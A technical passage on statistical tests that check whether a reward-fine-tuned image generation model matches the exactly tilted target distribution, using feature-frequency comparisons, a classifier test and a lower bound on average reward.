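For a GenEval prompt that asks for a zebra to the right of a fire hydrant, one would compare the base model's passing pictures with the tuned model's. If 30 percent of the base model's passing pictures showed a city street but 60 percent of the tuned model's did, tuning would have made city streets more common even though the reward provided no evidence for them.

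An 80 percent chance of detecting a change from 30 to 40 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, would require about 350 passing pictures from each model. At a base pass rate of 24 percent, the developer would need to generate about 1,500 pictures from the base model for one prompt. For rewards that vary continuously, the developer would group pictures into narrow ranges of reward. Within a range of width Δ, an exact tilt can still change the relative odds of two pictures by a factor of up to exp(Δ/α), so Δ must be small compared with α.

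A trained classifier could check many features at once. The developer would mix equal numbers of tuned and base pictures for each prompt and train a network to tell them apart. Under an exact tilt, the log-odds that picture x came from the tuned model are

log(p*(x)/p_base(x)) = r(x)/α − log Z

For each prompt, the best possible classifier would therefore need only the reward. If a network that is also given the picture does better on new examples, the tuned model is not an exact tilt. The model may fail this test only because of tiny changes in texture, so the developer would still have to find out which features distinguish the tuned pictures. If the model passes, the classifier may have been too weak to detect a difference.

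Neither test works well when fine-tuning pushes so hard that the base model almost never produces pictures with comparable rewards. There is still a simple check on the average reward. Since the maximum of the objective J is α log Z, and the KL penalty is never negative, the average reward under p* must be at least α log Z. If a fraction q of base-model pictures have a reward of at least c, then the average reward under p* must be at least

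c − α log(1/q)

Adjoint Matching's weakest setting is α = 0.001. At that setting, if one in 1,000 base-model pictures for a given prompt has an ImageReward of at least 1.8, an exactly tilted model must average at least 1.793 on that prompt. A developer could test this with several thousand base-model pictures. A tuned model with a lower average would not have reached the tilted distribution p*, whatever its diversity.
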